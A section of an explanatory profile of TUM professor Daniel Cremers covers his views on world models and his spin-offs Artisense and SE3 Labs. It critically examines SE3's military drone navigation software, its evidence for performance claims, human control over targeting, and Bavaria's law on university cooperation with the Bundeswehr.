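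His claim is hard to dispute if it means only that a robot has to predict its surroundings somehow. His stronger claim, that this ability will come from a different line of research, is an open question. To confirm it, a dedicated world model would have to do better on the same tasks than a general model that people already use for other things.

### Tesla, Waymo and the problem of scale

In the Everlast interview, Cremers also discussed the competition between Tesla and Waymo and what Germany must do to stay competitive. MCML's summary does not include his conclusions on either topic.

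Tesla and Waymo differ on how much a machine can learn from cameras alone, a question Cremers has worked on for years. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo's cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance in daylight or darkness by timing the reflection of a laser pulse.

A single moving camera cannot measure distance in this way. If every object in a street were twice as large and twice as far away, and the camera moved twice as fast, the video would be identical. LSD-SLAM and DSO, the mapping systems from Cremers's group, can therefore recover the shape of a street from one camera but not its size in metres. A car can work out the size from the speed of its wheels or from two cameras a known distance apart. It can also learn how large cars and people usually are and estimate the size from that, but the estimate fails when a toy car is lying in the road.

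Extra sensors cost money, and the software has to reconcile their readings when they conflict. More computing and training data can make up for some of what a camera does not measure, and Tesla and Waymo are making different bets on how much. Cremers's work with single cameras makes him well qualified to judge this, but it does not show which company he expects to win.

### Routine tasks, minds and the place of research

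Cremers's public statements about the benefits of AI are fairly modest. "The goal of AI is to make our lives easier", he said in a TUM interview, and he hoped that it would help above all with routine tasks, according to MCML's *Daniel Cremers on AI's Role in Improving Lives* (2024). MCML adds that his work deals with ethical challenges and effects on society, but does not name any. Using AI for routine tasks raises one, because those tasks may make up someone's entire job.

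Cremers gave a talk on AI in the Deutsches Museum's series for the general public in 2023 and spoke to mid-sized companies at TUM in 2024. According to MCML's *Daniel Cremers About AI and Machine Learning* (2024), he and Josef Griesbauer, a professor at Kempten University of Applied Sciences, discussed on YouTube in February 2024 what intelligence is, whether free will exists and what part emotions play in AI.

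In October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Cremers and his fellow directors Bischl and Seidl appeared on the *Industrial AI Podcast*. They discussed where core AI research should happen, the role of technology companies, and the competition for the best researchers, which MCML's notice calls a "battle for the best minds". Companies can offer higher salaries and far more computing power. But universities train most of the people those companies hire, and a professor can spend years on a problem that isn't tied to a product, as Cremers did with convex relaxation. FlowNet came from two university groups at a time when a small team could still train a leading network on its own machines.

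MCML's notices of these conversations list the subjects but not his answers. They don't include his views on how governments should regulate AI or on the dangers of more advanced systems. Because the notices are only a few sentences long, the omission is weak evidence of what he thinks.

### Two views of what Europe needs

Björn Ommer, an LMU professor and fellow MCML member whose group helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, speaks more directly about both subjects. According to MCML, he argued in a WDR 5 radio interview on 15 September 2026 that AI systems need external review and that Europe needs its own models. Within the following week, *Handelsblatt* and the broadcaster n-tv featured him in articles about the risks of AI.

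Ommer's and Cremers's arguments point to different priorities, though they do not directly contradict each other. Ommer is concerned with the AI people already use. If European companies and public offices depend on foreign models, someone abroad can change the terms or withdraw the service, and European reviewers may be unable to inspect the models. Waiting for the next kind of AI does not address these risks.

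Cremers's prediction about world models suggests spending the money elsewhere, although MCML does not report him drawing that conclusion. If the next breakthrough comes in machines that move, a European language model might catch up just as the competition shifts to robots and cars. Germany's large car and machinery industries have factories where such systems could learn and customers who would buy them. This argument only works if world models are a separate technology from language models. If general language models prove good at controlling robots, Europe would need strong ones for its factories as well, and Ommer's priority would serve both purposes.

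European governments have now put more money into something close to Ommer's idea. In *L'Europe lance EFAI*, dated 2 December 2026, the French presidency announced the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), a public-private initiative for "sovereign" AI research that is separate from ELAI. It is to work on frontier models and reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers, with initial funding of more than €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That is roughly 60 times the sum listed for the call that ELAI probably won.

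Cremers's European contacts have often been French. MCML held a French-German machine learning symposium in 2021, and he presented the centre in Paris in April 2024. In February 2025 he met the French science minister, Philippe Baptiste, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. EFAI expects to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

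## Artisense, SE3 Labs and military use

Cremers has also founded companies to sell what his group develops. Artisense, which a Japanese competitor bought, made software that lets cars and robots use cameras to find their position. SE3 Labs applies similar methods to drones, mostly for armed forces.

### Artisense and its sale to Kudan

Cremers and the entrepreneur Andrej Kulikov founded Artisense in 2016 as a TUM spin-off, according to Project A (2020), one of its investors. Its main technology was direct SLAM, the brightness-based mapping that Cremers's group was working on at the time. In April 2018, Tech.eu (2018) reported new funding for the company and Cremers's appointment as its chief scientific officer. Munich Startup's *4.1 million euros for Munich-based deeptech startup Artisense* describes the company's plan to build 3D maps in real time using any camera on the market.

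The company and the university group overlapped. Rui Wang worked as a senior researcher at Artisense while writing his doctoral thesis under Cremers. Wang and Cremers also co-authored, with others, 4Seasons, a 2021 dataset for testing SLAM on drives in different seasons and weather, which FAU's *Artisense GmbH* lists among the company's papers.

Kudan, a listed company in Tokyo, sold SLAM software that relied on landmarks. In January 2020 it agreed to buy its rival Artisense in three steps, partly to give Artisense's staff a reason to stay. Kudan completed the purchase on 10 December 2021, a year ahead of the deadline, according to Bridge Report's *Kudan term ended March 2022* (2022). In the last step, it bought 62.6% of Artisense's shares for 1.75 billion yen (about €14 million at the time), paid in new Kudan shares. It then wrote off the full value of that 62.6% stake, citing a conservative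 earnings forecast.

Taro Murai, the head of Kudan's American business, called Artisense "our next growth engine" in *Kudan awarded for its SLAM technology* (Wörner, 2021). He pointed to ArtiSLAM, a packaged product that customers could test on ready-made hardware. According to Bridge Report, about 20 engineers were doing research and development under Cremers in 2022. The German company, now called Kudan Germany, averaged three employees in both 2023 and 2024 and lost about €551,000 in 2024, according to its *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2024 bis zum 31.12.2024* (2025). Kudan may employ other former Artisense staff elsewhere, so these accounts don't show how much of the technology is still in use.

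### The founding and funding of SE3 Labs

Cremers met Lukas Köstler at a climbing gym, according to TUM's *Startup SE3 Labs develops spatial AI* (2026). Köstler then became a doctoral student in his group, as did Simon Klenk. Köstler also worked for Tesla, where he first thought of starting SE3 Labs. He told Lunden (2026), in *SE3 Labs unveils its spatial AI tools for defence*, that he wanted to solve a similarly hard problem in Europe and approached Cremers first. The three founded the company in 2023, with Köstler as chief executive, Klenk as chief technology officer and Cremers as chief science officer.

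In 2024 the federal economics ministry gave SE3 Labs between €140,001 and €150,000 in start-up grants, and Bavaria gave between €30,001 and €40,000, according to the company's entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags SE3 Labs GmbH*, 2026). The company registered as a lobbyist in October 2025. It lists the Bundeswehr (Germany's armed forces), armaments and defence policy as its interests, and belongs to several defence associations.

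SE3 Labs disclosed on 26 June 2026 that it had raised €5.5 million from investors. On 12 November it announced another $30 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Accel (Kahn, 2026, *SE3, a startup building 'spatial intelligence' for military drones, raises $30 million*). By then it had dropped "Labs" from its name. It plans to grow from about 40 employees to 120 and open offices in London, Berlin, Poland, and the Nordic and Baltic countries. Köstler expects defence to drive revenue for at least the next year, while a small team explores civilian robots.

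### What the name means

SE(3), the special Euclidean group in three dimensions, is the set of all rigid motions, the ways of moving an object without bending, stretching or mirroring it. Each one takes a point x to

Rx + t

where R is a rotation and t is a shift. The shift has three numbers. The rotation is a table of nine, but the requirement that it preserve all lengths and angles leaves only three free, for example a drone's heading, pitch and roll. Six numbers therefore describe exactly where a drone is and which way it points. Mathematicians call the set a group because two rigid motions in a row make another one, and because every rigid motion can be undone.

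This allows several drones to share a map. Ignoring height, suppose drone A is 200 metres east and 100 metres north of a base, faces north, and detects a vehicle 300 metres straight ahead. The vehicle is then 200 metres east and 400 metres north of the base. Drone B is 500 metres east and 400 metres north of the base and faces east. From its position and heading, B can work out that the vehicle is 300 metres directly behind it, although its camera has never seen the vehicle.

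Any error in A's position carries over to the vehicle's estimated position. If A's heading is wrong by one degree, the estimate is off by about 5 metres. SE3 advertises an accuracy of under a metre, which at this distance requires a heading error below 0.2 degrees, even if the distance measurement is perfect.

### How the software works

A drone that relies on satellite navigation gets lost when an enemy jams the signal. SE3's software replaces the signal with visual-inertial odometry, which combines camera images with measurements of acceleration and rotation. The motion sensors also supply the scale in metres, which a single camera can't provide. But small errors add up. If the estimated position drifts by 1% of the distance flown, it is off by 100 metres after 10 kilometres, so the software also corrects the estimate by comparing camera images with a map.

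It then combines the video and sensor data from many drones and ground vehicles into one 3D picture, which Köstler compares to the mini map in a strategy game. Another layer labels objects and records how they relate. A soldier can ask for a route that suits a heavy vehicle. A soldier can also request reconnaissance, for example over a forest two kilometres to the north, and a suitable drone takes off and reports back.

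Cremers expects world models to bring the next breakthrough in AI, but SE3's product relies on an ordinary language model. According to Kahn, classical computer vision condenses the sensor data into a database, which the language model searches. To plan a flight path, the model calls a conventional program that can avoid mountains or an enemy's line of sight. Köstler said that simply feeding the raw data to the language model "wouldn't work at all".

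Köstler calls navigation without satellites "very robust", but says much of the software for commanding a fleet still has to be built over the next one or two years.

### Evidence for the company's claims

Much of the public information about SE3's military use comes from the company. Tech.eu carried SE3's launch announcement in June 2026, and *Munich’s SE3 raises $30M to give Europe’s drones spatial intelligence* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the company's sales claims in November.

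| Statement | Published support |
|---|---|
| Investors have put in €5.5 million and $30 million | Köstler confirmed the smaller sum to Lunden; partners at Lakestar and Accel have commented publicly on their investments |
| SE3 has contracts with the Bundeswehr | Kahn reports development contracts and a demonstration; TUM reports use in numerous projects; neither gives a contract's value |
| Forces in Ukraine use the software | The company's statements, which Kahn and Stanciuc repeat without naming a unit or a result |
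| SE3 has shipped thousands of systems in two years | The company's statement in Stanciuc, without a list of customers |
| Exercises cut the "sensor-to-shooter" time by an order of magnitude | The launch announcement in Tech.eu, without the original time, the name of an exercise or any measurements |

The evidence for the contracts and funding is therefore stronger than the evidence for the performance claims. The software's use in Ukraine is plausible, and there may be good military reasons to withhold details, but outsiders can't judge how well it works there.

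The last row of the table, an order-of-magnitude cut in sensor-to-shooter time, deserves the most scrutiny. This is the time from detecting a target to firing at it, and an order of magnitude means roughly a tenfold cut. Suppose the process takes ten minutes, including three for a commander to decide. Even if software made every other step instant, three minutes would remain, so the commander would also have to decide faster to get the total down to one minute. If the claim is right, either the human decision originally took a tenth of the time or less, or people in the exercises made it more quickly.

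### Security, independence and human control

Köstler argues that a quicker decision is not necessarily a worse one, since a commander with a clear map may need fewer radio calls to understand the situation. He was quoted in an announcement by HENSOLDT (2026), a large German defence company that signed a memorandum with SE3 in June 2026. He also says that SE3's AI agents analyse sensor data, derive courses of action and reduce the mental load on soldiers. But a commander with less time also has less chance to notice a mistake, such as an ambulance identified as a target.

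The promise that one operator can direct many drones raises a similar problem. If 20 drones each need a decision every two minutes, the operator has six seconds for each decision. The software must therefore filter what the operator sees. Carlos Eduardo Espinal of Seedcamp, another investor, praises SE3's product for doing this, calling it a "discernment layer" that separates the urgent from the merely important. A critic would say that deciding what is urgent is part of the judgement that should stay with a person.

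Kahn reports that customers can set actions such as a take-off to require an operator's approval, so human control is possible but not guaranteed. The published descriptions contain no claim that the software can fire a weapon by itself, and no explanation of who must approve an attack. Kahn also recalls the serious disagreement over this issue in the United States, where the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company had ruled out the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

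Köstler points to German export law as a safeguard: "It's really the elected parliament that decides in the end what we will do." Parliament writes the law, but the federal government decides on individual export licences. Export rules govern who may buy the software and contain little on how closely soldiers must supervise it.

The case for SE3 rests on European security. Köstler believes that autonomy and spatial intelligence "will define European defence over the next 50 years". Klaus Hommels, founder of Lakestar, says that Europe's sovereignty depends on its ability to build critical defence technology, and that SE3 is developing some of it. This argument draws much of its strength from Russia's war against Ukraine, where both sides depend heavily on drones and an army that can't navigate under jamming is at a clear disadvantage.

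The argument from independence is less complete. SE3's system can run offline, so a foreign supplier could not switch it off mid-mission. But customers can choose which frontier language model it uses, and many of the best ones are American. The Bundeswehr faces the same trade-off between independence and capability. General Michael Vetter discussed it with Locker and Brink (2026) in *Souveränität heißt nicht Autarkie* ("sovereignty does not mean self-sufficiency") and explained why the Bundeswehr insists on its own operating system for drones.

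IMI (2025), a study by a German anti-militarist institute, objects to the industry as a whole. It argues that the public watches established arms makers such as Rheinmetall but largely overlooks start-ups, which supply large quantities of new weapons technology to Ukraine and elsewhere and are gaining enormously in value. SE3 first spoke to the media about its technology and customers in June 2026, more than two years after it was founded, but it was already in the public lobby register eight months earlier.

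### Bavaria's law on universities and the Bundeswehr

Some German universities commit themselves to civilian research through a "civil clause". The University of Bremen introduced the first in 1986. According to Goessner (2024), a critic of the Bavarian law, about 70 universities and colleges had one by 2024, but none was in Bavaria. He traces the idea to the peace movement of the 1980s and argues that academic freedom allows a university to limit itself this way.

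Bavaria banned such clauses in a law of 23 July 2024 to support the Bundeswehr. The law also obliged universities to cooperate with the Bundeswehr in cases determined by the state's science ministry. Wolfgang Fackler, of the governing CSU party, defended the bill in the state parliament, arguing that there is no freedom without security. Universität Bayern e. V., which represents the state's universities, broadly agreed with the government about the threat and the need for a cooperative attitude towards the Bundeswehr.

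The education union GEW and about 200 other claimants challenged the law. On 3 March 2026, Bavaria's constitutional court struck down the duty to cooperate, finding that it violated academic freedom and basic principles of the rule of law, according to GEW's *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026). The ban on civil clauses remains in force, the journalist Stemmler reported. In its *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), the court also held that citizens can't base this kind of challenge on the universities' right to govern themselves. Martina Borgendale of the GEW still called the ruling a great success, according to the newspaper junge Welt.

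In practice, the ruling leaves the choice mostly to individual researchers. The state can't force a professor to work with the Bundeswehr, and a Bavarian university can't adopt a civil clause to forbid it. SE3 already existed when the law was passed, and TUM had no civil clause, so the law removed no obstacle for the company. Such a clause would apply to research in Cremers's university group but would not directly bind a private company.

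### TUM's role and Cremers's own position

TUM openly supports SE3 through the TUM Venture Labs, which give start-ups access to research, equipment and market knowledge, and through UnternehmerTUM, the university's centre for business creation. The launch announcement also lists an UnternehmerTUM funding programme among the company's backers. This support is part of a broad policy at TUM, which counts more than 100 new companies a year. In July 2026 MCML, which Cremers helps to direct, publicised articles about SE3 in *The New York Times* and *Handelsblatt*.

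Professors at Bavarian state universities are usually civil servants, so they generally need permission for paid outside work, and the university can refuse if the work would interfere with their duties. Under the federal law on employee inventions, a university can also claim an invention that a professor makes in the job, but it must pay the professor 30% of the income from it. These rules cover time, money and conflicts of interest, but not whether a professor should help to build military technology. They matter most when a professor's university and company roles overlap, such as when a doctoral student works for a company that his supervisor co-founded.

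In TUM's article, Cremers says that SE3's software should "truly understand the three-dimensional world", including how buildings, streets and terrain relate to one another. Lunden and Kahn, who both interviewed Köstler, quote nothing from Cremers on weapons or human control. His role at SE3 doesn't show whether he would require a person to approve every attack, and the arguments of Köstler and the investors are not evidence of his view.
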